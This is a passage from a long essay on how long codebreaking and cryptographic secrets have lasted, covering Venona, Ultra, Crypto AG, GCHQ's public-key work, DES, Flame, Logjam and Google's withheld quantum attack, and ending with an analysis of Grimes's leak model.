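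Weisband admitted nothing. He served a year in prison for contempt of court after failing to follow a grand jury's instructions, but the government never tried him for espionage. Oliver Kirby, who had run the Russian section, recalled that the codebreaking agency was happy for Weisband to go quietly because it wanted as little publicity as possible. Compartmentation had failed to keep the secret from Weisband, but it did keep the FBI's investigators apart. The agents on his case did not know about Venona, and Robert Lamphere, the FBI man who worked with Gardner, said he had known nothing about the case.

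A message from June 1943 may also describe Weisband. The KGB's New York office reported that an agent with the cover name ZVENO had taken an Italian course at a place in Virginia whose name ended in "-ington", and would soon leave for Britain. The agent's contact was to greet him as Bill. Weisband had trained at Arlington Hall that June and sailed in July. NSA's classified history calls the identification only "possible", but its public history states it as fact. The codebreakers did not recover this version of the message until 1979, twelve years after Weisband died.

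Kim Philby, an MI6 officer spying for Moscow, arrived in Washington in October 1949 as MI6's representative. From April 1950 he regularly received new Venona translations, so he could follow the search for a Soviet source, cover-named HOMER, who had supplied British diplomatic telegrams in 1944 and 1945. HOMER was Donald Maclean of the Foreign Office. As the investigators closed in, Philby had Maclean warned, and in May 1951 Maclean fled with Guy Burgess, another Soviet agent. London recalled Philby in June. Three months later the codebreakers first recovered the cover name STANLEY, which turned out to be Philby's.

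Once Moscow learned of the codebreaking, it could stop reusing one-time pad pages and warn agents who were in danger, but it could not take back messages the Americans had already recorded. Discovery usually ends a codebreaker's advantage because the target changes the cipher, but in Venona the advantage lay in old messages and lasted for decades after Moscow found out.

The Soviet Union also had to avoid showing what it knew. Spartacus Educational's *William Weisband* claims that Soviet intelligence kept using the endangered cipher to hide Weisband's warning, but told its officers to report mainly what they learned from newspapers and personal contacts. If so, Moscow faced the same problem as the British with Ultra. *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*, an article on a researcher's website, gives a less flattering explanation for at least one case, the messages between Canberra and Moscow that remained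 readable until 1948. It attributes them to a failure to replace the faulty pads.

The CIA's director, John Deutch, released the first translations in July 1995, according to *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996). The secret had already begun to leak, and NSA's classified history, finished that March, mentions that the name Venona had appeared widely in public. But people who had argued since the 1940s about whether the accused spies were guilty could now read the messages for themselves. The releases of 1995 and 1996 included about 2,900 messages, according to *Venona*.

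### What happened on Black Friday?

The Americans lost much more useful sources in 1948. The army's codebreakers had been reading current messages of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. *The Korean War* (2005), an NSA history, compares this with the successes of the Second World War. Then, within months, every cipher system they had been reading became unreadable. American codebreakers called the loss "Black Friday".

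Accounts disagree about the date of "Black Friday", when the United States and Britain lost access to high-grade Soviet messages. *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* dates it to Friday, 29 October 1948, and describes a single coordinated change. *The Korean War* spreads the losses over several months, with none at the end of a week. Another story, which circulated inside NSA, put the loss on 20 December 1949 and held that it ended the reading of Soviet diplomatic messages. That day was a Tuesday, and Benson and Phillips dismiss the story as a legend. The most important date for understanding the cause may be 15 November 1948, when the head of GCHQ wrote to his American counterpart about the sudden disappearance of high-grade messages. By then the loss was obvious to both countries.

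Most later writers blame Weisband for the loss. *William Weisband* (Gonzalez, 2020) treats it as a Soviet intelligence coup, and *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History* calls him the most damaging spy ever to penetrate American intelligence. NSA's *Days of Bourbon* says only that he "probably" alerted Moscow.

Frank Rowlett, a senior American codebreaker, thought a spy had probably warned the Soviet Union, but he recalled that the official inquiry credited the Soviets' own security staff with noticing that their ciphers were weak. A US Navy study of October 1948 also found no clear evidence of a leak. It discussed a Soviet order from that August to send enciphered messages by land line wherever possible. The order would keep messages away from foreign radio receivers whether or not the cipher was sound, so a cautious government might have given it without any warning from a spy.

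The investigators did not know about Weisband, so their verdict is weaker evidence than if they had considered him and ruled him out. Benson and Phillips, who did consider him, concluded that he had enough access to betray nearly all the work on Soviet ciphers, but that no particular change could be traced to him with certainty. Spartacus Educational quotes an internal Soviet memorandum of February 1948 that describes a year's supply of "very valuable documentary material" from Weisband. The Soviets therefore had his reports well before the Allies took stock of their losses that autumn.

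That makes him the most likely cause, though the official inquiry may have been partly right too. After a spy's report, Soviet security staff still had to decide which systems to replace, and they may already have doubted some of them. Moscow had documents, while the Germans, who had also received a correct warning in August 1943, had only two sentences from an informant who quoted no decrypts.

### Why Britain kept Ultra secret until 1974

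Moscow had learned about Ultra in much the same way. The Soviet agent at Bletchley in 1943 was John Cairncross, a Scottish civil servant who worked on decrypts of German air force messages. Anyone in Moscow who compared the decrypts he smuggled out with the official British summaries would have known where the summaries really came from. Ultra was therefore hidden from Germany but not from the Soviet Union, which had no reason to expose a source that was helping it fight the German army.

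British officials did not know this when they decided in 1945 to keep Ultra secret. Cairncross confessed to British investigators in 1964, but the government said nothing for another ten years, so keeping the secret from Moscow cannot have been the only purpose.

British officials kept the codebreaking secret partly because they feared that news of it would give Germans an excuse for losing the Second World War. Many Germans had refused to accept that their army lost the First. A more lasting reason was that GCHQ was still attacking foreign ciphers. Many governments used rotor machines after the war, and proof that the British had broken the best-known one would have encouraged them to buy something better.

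A stronger version of this explanation, popular but doubtful, is that Britain gave or sold captured Enigma machines to its former colonies and other friendly states, then read their messages for years. Some captured machines did remain in use, for example in Norway, but writers who repeat the larger claim rarely cite a document for it. Britain would also have had good reason for silence even if it had never given away an Enigma, because disclosure could have warned any government with a similar machine.

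The secret lasted partly because readers ignored or misunderstood what was already in print. Deutsch found claims about broken German ciphers in French and German publications, usually beside other sensational and implausible stories, so historians dismissed them all. In 1967, the year of the Polish book on Enigma, David Kahn published a huge history of codebreaking. He reported that the Soviet Union had solved Enigma messages by 1942 but listed no Western success against the machine. He mentioned Ultra once and seems to have taken it for another name for Magic.

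Winterbotham's book of 1974 revealed little about how the Allies had broken Enigma that Bertrand's French book had not revealed in 1973. Deutsch considers Bertrand's book much more reliable on that subject, because Winterbotham wrote largely from memory. But Winterbotham wrote in English, had helped to run the system that delivered Ultra to commanders, and described what Ultra had done in battles his readers already knew about. Historians had to reconsider much of the war in the West after 1974, though they could have started a year earlier, when Bertrand published the essential fact.

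### The firm that sold weakened machines

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it through a foundation in Liechtenstein. The company sold secure machines to a few friendly countries. Most other customers got machines with a hidden weakness that let American and West German codebreakers read their messages.

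Many of these machines added a key stream to the message, as Tunny had done. A designer who wants to betray the customer can make the stream look random while giving it a structure that greatly reduces the number of keys a codebreaker must try. Suppose a machine has 10²⁴ possible keys, but someone who knows about the flaw needs to try only 10⁹. A computer that tests a million keys a second would need about 32 billion years for the first search and 17 minutes for the second. The customer sees only the larger number, and a similarly large number of keys had reassured the Germans about Enigma.

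Some customers became suspicious. Argentina believed that its machines had exposed its messages in the Falklands War of 1982. Crypto sent a mathematician to Buenos Aires, who blamed an old speech scrambler and insisted that the main cipher machine was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. In 1986 President Reagan justified an attack on Libya by describing messages that Libya had sent about a bombing in Berlin. That alarmed Iran, which used the same supplier. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who apparently knew nothing about the arrangement, and held him for nine months. Several countries suspended or cancelled their contracts after he told his story to the press, but Iran soon resumed its purchases.

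Like Tokyo in May 1941, these governments had a general suspicion but no proof of a particular fault. If they gave up the machines, they would need others, and a government without strong cryptographers of its own could not tell whether the next supplier was more honest. The Soviet Union and China avoided the problem by never becoming customers.

The *Baltimore Sun* reported in 1995 that the Americans had rigged the machines. The ownership and the full history came out only in February 2020, when the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF published them, based on internal CIA and BND accounts. The BND had sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA had left in 2018. Later in 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993. As with Venona, other governments and their spies knew the secret well before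 the public did.

This differed from the intellectual advances that Rejewski and Tutte made. Designing a flaw that foreign experts overlook takes mathematical skill, and the NSA supplied much of it, but the CIA and the BND could use that skill only because they owned the company that built the machines. The machines also put evidence of the flaw in every customer's office. In the 1970s a Crypto engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently corrected the weakness in Syria's machines on his own initiative. The NSA complained when it could no longer read Syrian messages, and the company dismissed him. A mathematical method that an agency keeps in its own files gives a rival's engineers nothing comparable to examine.

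## How long can a mathematical discovery stay with one party?

Where the dates are known, the discoverers kept a mathematical idea to themselves for one to sixteen years. GCHQ was two to six years ahead of American academics in public-key cryptography. IBM and the NSA were about sixteen years ahead with an attack called differential cryptanalysis, and Google was about a year ahead with a more efficient quantum attack. These leads ended when other people worked out the same ideas, without spying or access to anyone's messages or machines.

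### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The ciphers of the Second World War all needed a secret key that sender and receiver had agreed on in advance, so armies had to deliver lists of keys to every unit. James Ellis of GCHQ asked whether the shared key was necessary. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, traces Ellis's interest to an older American idea for telephones, in which the receiver adds noise to the line and subtracts it from the incoming signal. An eavesdropper hears the message masked by noise, and the sender needs no key.

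In 1970 Ellis proved that a cipher could work on the same principle, but his scheme depended on large tables and was impractical. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can encipher a message with the product, but deciphering it requires the two primes, and there is no known way for an ordinary computer to find them in a reasonable time if the product is large enough.

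In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to create a shared key over an open line. For example, Alice and Bob publicly agree on the prime 23 and the number 5, and after every calculation they keep only the remainder on division by 23. Alice secretly chooses 6, calculates 5⁶ and sends Bob the result, 8. Bob secretly chooses 15, calculates 5¹⁵ and sends Alice the result, 19. Alice then calculates 19⁶ and Bob calculates 8¹⁵. Both get 2, the shared key, because both have raised 5 to the power 6 × 15. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but needs one of the secret exponents to calculate the key. She can try every possible exponent when the prime is as small as 23, but not when it has several hundred digits.

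Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the public-key idea and this method of exchanging keys in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA, which is essentially Cocks's cipher, in 1977. GCHQ was therefore six years ahead on the general idea, four on the cipher and two on the key exchange. It revealed that it had been first only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died and 27 years after his first paper. For the last 21 of those years the idea was public, and GCHQ was hiding only its earlier discovery.

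The evidence that GCHQ was first comes from its own files. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* describes six papers, written between 1970 and 1987, that GCHQ began to release in 1997. In 2016 the agency also published two of Ellis's papers from 1970, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. The security researcher Ross Anderson questioned GCHQ's claims, according to a note in a web copy of Singh (1999) in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*. But Schneier reports that experts believe them, and Diffie, who had the most to lose, accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel.

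GCHQ seems to have gained little from being first. The three men worked in the branch that supplied secure codes to the British government and armed forces, and a better way to distribute keys does not help anyone read foreign messages. The method is most useful to strangers, such as a shopper and a website, but British embassies and army units already had couriers to deliver keys. Calculations with very large numbers were also slow on the computers of the 1970s. If GCHQ had put the method into equipment for thousands of users, the secret would have been much harder to keep.

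### What IBM knew about DES

The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, was the American government's cipher for civilian data. An IBM team that included Coppersmith developed it around 1974, and it became a national standard in 1977, according to his paper *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. DES scrambles text in 16 rounds. Each round adds part of the key, then replaces small groups of bits (ones and zeros) with others from fixed tables called S-boxes. The standard included the tables but not IBM's criteria for choosing them, so some outsiders suspected a hidden weakness.

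Differential cryptanalysis looks at pairs of messages. DES adds the key bit by bit, so the key cancels out of the difference between two texts, as it did with the two long Tunny messages. The S-boxes do change the difference, but they produce some changes more often than others. Here is an invented S-box for three bits:

| In | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
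| Out | 011 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 100 | 000 | 111 | 010 |

Suppose the cipher adds one unknown key before the table and another after it. The attacker gets it to encipher 110 and 111, which differ only in the last bit. The second key hides the table's two outputs but not the difference between them, which is 100. Only two pairs of inputs that differ only in the last bit produce that difference: 010 with 011, and 100 with 101. The first key must have turned 110 into one of those four values, so the first key must be 100, 101, 010 or 011, which leaves four of the eight possible keys.

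When a cipher has many rounds, the attacker has to predict how the difference will change through most of them. If the prediction holds in each round with probability 1/4 (another invented figure), it holds through 15 rounds for about one pair in a billion, because 4¹⁵ ≈ 1.07 × 10⁹. If better S-boxes reduce the probability to 1/8, the attacker needs about 35 trillion pairs. The choice of S-boxes therefore largely determines whether the attack is practical.

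In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1990) broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. They could break versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. DES's lookup tables, called S-boxes, resisted the attack much better than random tables would have. According to an encyclopedia article in SolarSPELL, a digital library, this resistance strongly suggested that IBM had known about the attack in the 1970s.

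Biham and Shamir added a remark to *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith had confirmed, shortly before the book went to the publishers, that his team had known of the attack in 1974. He later described the safeguards against it in print. Because of them, an attacker must choose more than 10¹⁵ bytes (a thousand terabytes) of text and have the owner of the key encipher it.

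The clue had been in print since the 1970s, but outsiders could recognise it only after rediscovering the attack. Until then, the unexplained tables led them to suspect a hidden flaw, although IBM had secretly made the tables unusually strong.

The journalist Steven Levy, whom the encyclopedia article cites, reported that the NSA had asked IBM to keep quiet. Coppersmith explained that the technique "can be a very powerful tool, used against many schemes" and that publishing it might harm national security. Schneier's textbook, *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, also mentions the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography. Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since then, but Coppersmith did not answer.

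The longest lead among these cases is sixteen years, but nobody outside the agencies knows how useful it was. Any government that designed a cipher of this kind without the same safeguards may have been vulnerable. However, the attack requires a large amount of text chosen by the attacker, and eavesdroppers usually cannot make a foreign embassy encipher that text.

### The forged signature in Flame

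In May 2012 researchers found Flame, an espionage program that had infected computers in the Middle East. It spread disguised as a Microsoft update, which required a forged digital signature. A digital signature normally covers only a short fingerprint calculated from the file. The signature Flame forged used MD5, which reduces any file to a 128-bit fingerprint. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a malicious one with the same fingerprint, a signature on the harmless file will also be valid for the malicious one.

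In a chosen-prefix attack, the attacker starts with two different files and calculates extra data to add to each so that their fingerprints match. Marc Stevens, a cryptanalyst at the Dutch research institute CWI, had developed such an attack with colleagues and used it in 2008 to undermine the security of websites. Their method became public in June 2009. According to CWI, Stevens at first assumed that Flame's makers had used this method, then discovered that they had used a variant he did not know.

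He had only the forged certificate, not the harmless file that Microsoft's system had signed. But MD5 attacks need small, specific differences between the two files. His software could try each likely difference, calculate what the missing file would have contained, and check whether MD5's internal values for the two files then converged as they do in an attack. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, later recovered considerably more about the method from the same evidence.

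The slides *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* estimate that the forgery probably cost 10 to 100 times as much as the 2008 attack, and raise the question of whether Flame's makers had a faster algorithm or just more computers. Nobody has established when the makers designed their variant of the attack, so their lead can't be measured. A similar attack was already public, so they were probably ahead by only one refinement. They lost the secret by using it, because every copy of Flame carried the forged signature, which contained enough information to reconstruct much of the method.

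### The capability that Logjam inferred

Researchers found evidence of a secret method in Flame, but they can also estimate what a state could do with a public one. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described an attack called Logjam on the key exchange that Williamson, Diffie and Hellman had discovered. Most of the work of finding a secret exponent depends only on the prime, and many servers used the same few primes. An attacker could therefore do one enormous calculation for a popular prime and then break each connection that used it with far less computation.

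The team did this for the most common 512-bit prime, and estimated that an academic group could do the same for a 768-bit prime and a state for a 1,024-bit one. Breaking one 1,024-bit prime would let a state listen to connections to 18 per cent of the million most popular secure websites. Breaking a second would expose 66 per cent of servers for virtual private networks, which organisations use to protect their internal traffic. *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?*, a summary by the same researchers, estimates that a few hundred million dollars would pay for a machine that could break one 1,024-bit prime a year.

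Leaked NSA documents showed that the agency was attacking private networks, and Adrian and colleagues found the description consistent with a break of this kind. This is weak evidence, because the agency might instead have stolen the keys or tampered with the equipment. If the capability existed, it depended mainly on money and machines, as the later bombes did, since the method of calculation was public.

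Another clue had been the NSA's advice to move to elliptic-curve cryptography, which is not known to share the weakness. Freedom to Tinker (2015) observes that people tend to ignore such advice when it isn't explained, and that many specialists distrusted the NSA because it had apparently tried to plant weaknesses in cryptographic standards. A secretive agency that wants to protect its own side can recommend a safer system, but it can't explain why without revealing the attack.

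### A quantum attack with the details withheld

Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve in place of ordinary numbers, and its security depends on a similar hidden multiplier. Websites, messaging services and Bitcoin all rely on it. A large enough quantum computer could find the multiplier, though no existing machine comes close. For years, researchers had openly published estimates of how large a quantum computer attacks like this would need. According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, the estimated number of quantum bits, or qubits, needed to break a common RSA key fell from a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019.

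In March 2026 Google broke with this practice. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break Bitcoin's curve in minutes, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. But they withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the quantum computer. They reasoned that defenders needed to know what resources an attack would require, while attackers would benefit from the method. According to SecurityWeek, Google developed this approach in coordination with the US government.

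Google published a zero-knowledge proof so that others would believe its claim. Such a proof convinces others that a statement is true without telling them why. Google's program tested a secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, counted its qubits and its most resource-intensive operations (Toffoli gates), and produced a proof that the circuit had passed. In April the security firm Trail of Bits showed that the program had bugs. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the firm forged a valid proof for a circuit that supposedly used no Toffoli gates. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims did not depend on them.

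The secret lasted two months. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published complete circuits that needed about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. Gidney (2026), who had found the improvement at Google about a year earlier, congratulated him the same day in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. He explained that four months before the announcement his team had published a more efficient multiplication method for an unrelated quantum algorithm, and that multiplication is also the step that uses the most resources in the attack. Anyone who read the earlier papers could apply the method to the attack, as Schrottenloher did.

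*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public contest in which more than a hundred people, working with AI agents, tried to minimise the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July they had reached 1.496 billion, about half of Google's 2.993 billion, but their task was easier because the contest supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. A version that fits into the full attack scored about 1.96 billion, roughly a third below Google's figure. A later entry, the starting point for *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026), used 1,227 qubits and 722,917 Toffoli gates, which gives about 0.89 billion on the easier task.

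Gidney now thinks Google should have published its solution. By saying that it had one but would not share it, Google drew attention to the problem in a very small field, and he sees the contest as a direct result. People also search harder and longer when they know an answer exists. He adds that if code-breaking quantum computers already existed, criminals would know from a proof of this kind exactly whom to threaten.

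Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, guessed from the start that rivals would soon find the circuit once they knew it existed. The secrecy reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needed and did not publish the answer. The cryptographers he most respected rejected the comparison and told him that decades of experience favoured publishing. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, took the nuclear comparison as a warning to replace vulnerable systems quickly, because the next advance might come without an announcement.

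A secret circuit would still need a machine to run on. Lawfare argues that a government could hardly build such a machine unnoticed, because the leading experts are few and well known, and others would notice if they left their jobs or stopped publishing. It accepts that this may become less true as the industry grows.

### What ended the leads

| Discovery | Secret discovery | Outside discovery | Exclusive lead | What ended it |
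|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key idea (Ellis) | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | Independent discovery |
| RSA-type cipher (Cocks) | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | Independent discovery |
| Key exchange (Williamson) | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years | Independent discovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years | Independent discovery |
| Flame's MD5 variant | Unknown | 2012, partly reconstructed | Unknown | The forged signature |
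| Breaking 1,024-bit key exchange | Unproven | 2015, as an estimate | None measurable | Published theory and leaks |
| Cheaper elliptic-curve attack | About mid-2025 | June 2026 | About 1 year | Related papers and an announcement |

The number of people working on a problem probably matters, but it does not explain why public-key cryptography stayed secret for a shorter time than differential cryptanalysis. Few academics studied ciphers in the mid-1970s, yet they caught up with Ellis in six years. One likely reason is that computer networks had made key distribution a problem for them too. Differential cryptanalysis was harder to find because IBM had built DES to resist it. Biham and Shamir developed their first version against FEAL, a weaker cipher by Shoji Miyaguchi, and could do so only after someone had published a cipher on which the attack worked well.

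Google's case shows most clearly how an announcement can shorten a lead. No one matched Gidney's idea in the roughly ten months before the announcement, but someone did two months after it. The announcement may not be the only cause, since the multiplication paper had also been out for only part of that time. Gidney himself thinks both contributed.

All these leads are measured up to the date when somebody published, so another secret agency may have caught up sooner. If Soviet mathematicians had found public-key cryptography in 1972, GCHQ would probably not have known. Codebreakers usually notice when a break ends, because they can no longer read the messages, but the owner of a mathematical idea gets no such signal when a rival finds it too.

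The length of a lead is also a poor guide to its value. Britain had Ultra for about five years and used it to sink Rommel's supply ships and steer convoys past U-boats. GCHQ had a lead of up to six years in public-key cryptography and apparently changed very little with it. Google's one-year lead ended before anyone had a quantum computer that could run the attack.

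## Are the cases we know about a fair sample?

The cases we know about are probably not a fair sample. Historians know most about breaks that lasted for years, affected a war and belonged to the side that won it. They know much less about breaks that ended quickly, and almost nothing about those that governments still keep secret. Judging all codebreaking by the famous cases therefore risks selection bias, because whether a break enters the record is connected with how it turned out. Leaving out the short breaks makes codebreaking secrets seem to last longer than they did, while leaving out the classified ones has the opposite effect.

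### How a break gets into the history books

Bletchley read Enigma for about five years, and thousands of people there produced decrypts, indexes and reports. A break that ended after three weeks because the enemy noticed might have left only a few folders, and generals would have had little to say about it in their memoirs.

The Allies' victory also affected which cases we know about. According to Meyer, historians know much less about the German army's codebreakers than about the navy's or the air force's, because the army's staff and papers had dispersed before the TICOM teams could find them. He thought the codebreakers might have hidden their records, as General Gehlen's army intelligence organisation did with its files on the Soviet forces.

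The British controlled the record of their intelligence work. In *Policing the Past*, Aldrich (2004) describes how, at the end of the war, officials expected to burn many intelligence papers and lock up others for decades. They told the official historians about Ultra but asked them to sign a document about the need to keep it out of their books.

The official intelligence history that Hinsley later led also began partly as an exercise in public relations. In 1968 Kim Philby published memoirs that portrayed British intelligence officers as bunglers. The next year Burke Trend, the cabinet secretary, and Dick White, a former head of MI6, argued for an authoritative account of what British intelligence had done in the war, which they hoped would restore its reputation. The secret services worried that the full story might instead damage that reputation by showing how uncoordinated the agencies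 had been. This background helps to explain why the government paid for a history of this particular period, though it doesn't make Hinsley's findings wrong.

The agencies had already written reports on their own wartime work. A reviewer of Ball's *Secret History* says these reports established the "triumphant" account of intelligence that scholars and the public have accepted ever since.

### A sample of 38 breaks out of 100

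An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose codebreakers made 100 breaks, of which 60 lasted less than a year and 40 lasted at least a year. If historians wrote up 10 per cent of the short breaks and 80 per cent of the long ones, the published record would contain 6 short breaks and 32 long ones. A reader would conclude that 84 per cent of breaks (32 of 38) lasted at least a year, when the true share was 40 per cent.

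The size of the error depends on how much likelier historians are to write up a long break than a short one. Here they are eight times likelier. The odds in the record are the true odds multiplied by that ratio:

(40/60) × 8 ≈ 5.33, or 84 per cent

A reader who knew the ratio could divide by it and recover the truth. Nobody knows the real ratio, and a record that shows 84 per cent could come from very different histories:

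| How much likelier a long break is to be written up (invented) | True share of long breaks |
|---|---|
| 8 times | 40% |
| 2 times | 73% |
| Equally likely | 84% |
| Half as likely | 91% |

The last row describes a world in which governments go on protecting their most durable breaks and release the ones that no longer matter.

### The files that are still closed

Something similar may be true of the Cold War. In *Behind the Enigma*, GCHQ's authorised history, Ferris (2021) describes the terms he wrote under. GCHQ has released almost everything from before the end of the Second World War, except for some technical details of codebreaking. For the years after 1945, he could not discuss codebreaking methods or the reading of neutral and friendly governments' diplomatic messages. GCHQ's partner agencies could also remove themselves from his account. Lomas and Murphy, discussing the plans for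 his book, called the official record of British codebreaking outside the Second World War "remarkably opaque".

The closed files probably contain many successes. Ferris writes that any competent agency could read the messages of a large number of neutral governments during the Cold War, particularly in the Middle East and Asia. He also reports that a Soviet system for encrypting several voice channels at once left some of them unencrypted by mistake, and that the British and Americans exploited the fault for 30 years.

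But Ferris also found that "there was no Ultra" against the Soviet Union, because the West could not regularly read its highest-level messages. He had wide access to GCHQ's policy files up to 1992, so the closed records are unlikely to contain a success on that scale against the Soviets.

The sample also depends on when someone counts the cases. In 1970, a historian listing the codebreaking successes of the 1940s would have included Purple, which became public about five years after the Americans solved it, but not Venona, which stayed officially secret until 1995. Ultra would have appeared at best as a rumour. The historian could reasonably have concluded that such secrets come out within a few years. Lists made today have the same problem. If an agency solved a cipher in 1970 and keeps the secret for 60 years, outsiders won't learn of it until 2030.

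Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge historian who probably knew about Ultra, warned ten years after the war that governments try to give historians "the key to all the drawers but one" and to persuade everyone that the last drawer holds nothing important.

### How long can 10,000 people keep a secret?

One could try to calculate how long a secret should last instead of relying on a patchy record. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) built a model for this to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance of exposing it each year, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough to end the secrecy.

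If N people know the secret and p is each person's yearly chance of exposing it, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance L that the secret has come out after t years is then:

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals. His lowest estimate came from PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 after about six years. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about it and that the chance of exposure within that time was one half. This gives p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four in a million.

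Ultra stayed secret for 29 years after the war. With 10,000 people and p = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the chance of a leak in any one year is about 3.9 per cent, so:

L = 1 − exp(−29 × 0.0392) ≈ 0.68

Under this model, Ultra therefore had a 68 per cent chance of being revealed by 1974, so it was lucky but not very surprising that it stayed secret that long.

The result depends heavily on how many people could have given the secret away. Most of Bletchley's staff knew little beyond their own jobs. If only 1,000 of them (an invented figure) knew enough to reveal the secret, the chance of exposure falls to 11 per cent. If all of the roughly 22,000 people at the British and American centres knew enough, the chance rises to 91 per cent.

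The formula also understates the chance of exposure for very large groups. Grimes describes the expression in square brackets as the average number of leaks a year, but he calculates it as the chance of at least one, which cannot be more than 1. Even if everyone on Earth knew a secret, the formula would take three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. This is why his moon-landing hoax, with 411,000 participants, takes 3.68 years to reach that level and his suppressed cancer cure, with 714,000, takes 3.17. If he had used the true average, N × p, the cancer cure would take about one year. For Ultra, the change would only raise the chance of exposure from 68 per cent to 69.

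Grimes did correct another mistake. For a group that changed in size, the original paper used the number of people at the end of the period as if it had been the same throughout. When the people who knew a secret gradually died, the calculated chance that it had already come out began to fall, which is impossible. By 1 February 2016 readers were discussing a "basic mathematical flaw" in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016). A month later Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk as it changes:

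L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

Here h(s) is the yearly chance of a leak at time s, calculated from the number of people who know the secret at that time.

Suppose Bletchley's staff grew steadily from 130 to 10,000 over six years. The original method treats all 10,000 as present from the start and gives a 21 per cent chance of exposure by the end. The corrected method gives 11 per cent. The two methods agree when the number of people stays constant, so the figure of 68 per cent doesn't change. Grimes used the corrected version again in a later article, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

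### Estimating leaks from secrets that leaked

A more serious problem is that all three scandals used to estimate p are secrets that came out. A sample that leaves out the secrets that were kept tends to overstate how easily secrets leak.

Imagine 100 secrets, each with a 1 per cent chance of exposure every year (again, invented figures). After 30 years about 26 of them have come out, on average after 14 years. If Grimes's method is applied to a typical one of these, it gives a yearly rate of about ln 2 / 14, or 5 per cent, which is five times too high. To get the right answer, a researcher would also have to count the years during which the other 74 stayed secret:

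26 / (26 × 14 + 74 × 30) ≈ 0.01

For real secrets nobody can do this, because nobody outside knows how many there are.

Grimes accepted that his cases might make p too high, but thought his other choices more than offset this. Far fewer than 30,000 people would have known about PRISM. If 300 did, p would be 100 times higher than his figure. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which is larger. Even among his three scandals, the highest rate is 60 times the lowest.

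Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the same complaint about the sample and disputes the assumption that a single leak is enough to end a secret. Before Snowden, a telephone company technician named Mark Klein and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and William Binney, had disclosed parts of the agency's surveillance without much effect. Snowden succeeded because he had documents. Hagen wants to protect conspiracy theories from easy dismissal, and some of his examples are weak, including reported confessions about the Kennedy assassination. But his point about leaks fits Ultra well. In Grimes's model, either the leak to Moscow or the newspaper reports of 1945 would have ended the secret, but most of the public did not learn of it until 1974.

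### Did Ultra survive because its security was good?

Intelligence agencies' post-war security rules came largely from the war, and assumed that a codebreaking success would be lost if the enemy learned anything about it. Ultra had survived, so the rules appeared to have worked.

Meyer challenged both beliefs. The Germans found out in 1939 that the Poles had read Enigma, but they went on using it, so a secret can survive even after an enemy discovers part of it. He also said it does not follow from continued success that the security rules were correct and effective.

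He had good reason to credit luck. The Germans arrested and questioned Gustave Bertrand, the French officer who later published the story, but he did not tell them about Enigma. They apparently also caught some of the Polish codebreakers at the Spanish border and imprisoned them without finding out who they were. The two Polish officers whom Pietsch questioned at Hamburg had been German prisoners for about three years before they talked about Enigma. Meyer concluded that the Allied success had been "hanging by a very slender thread", and thought the war might have gone very differently with a few more interrogations.

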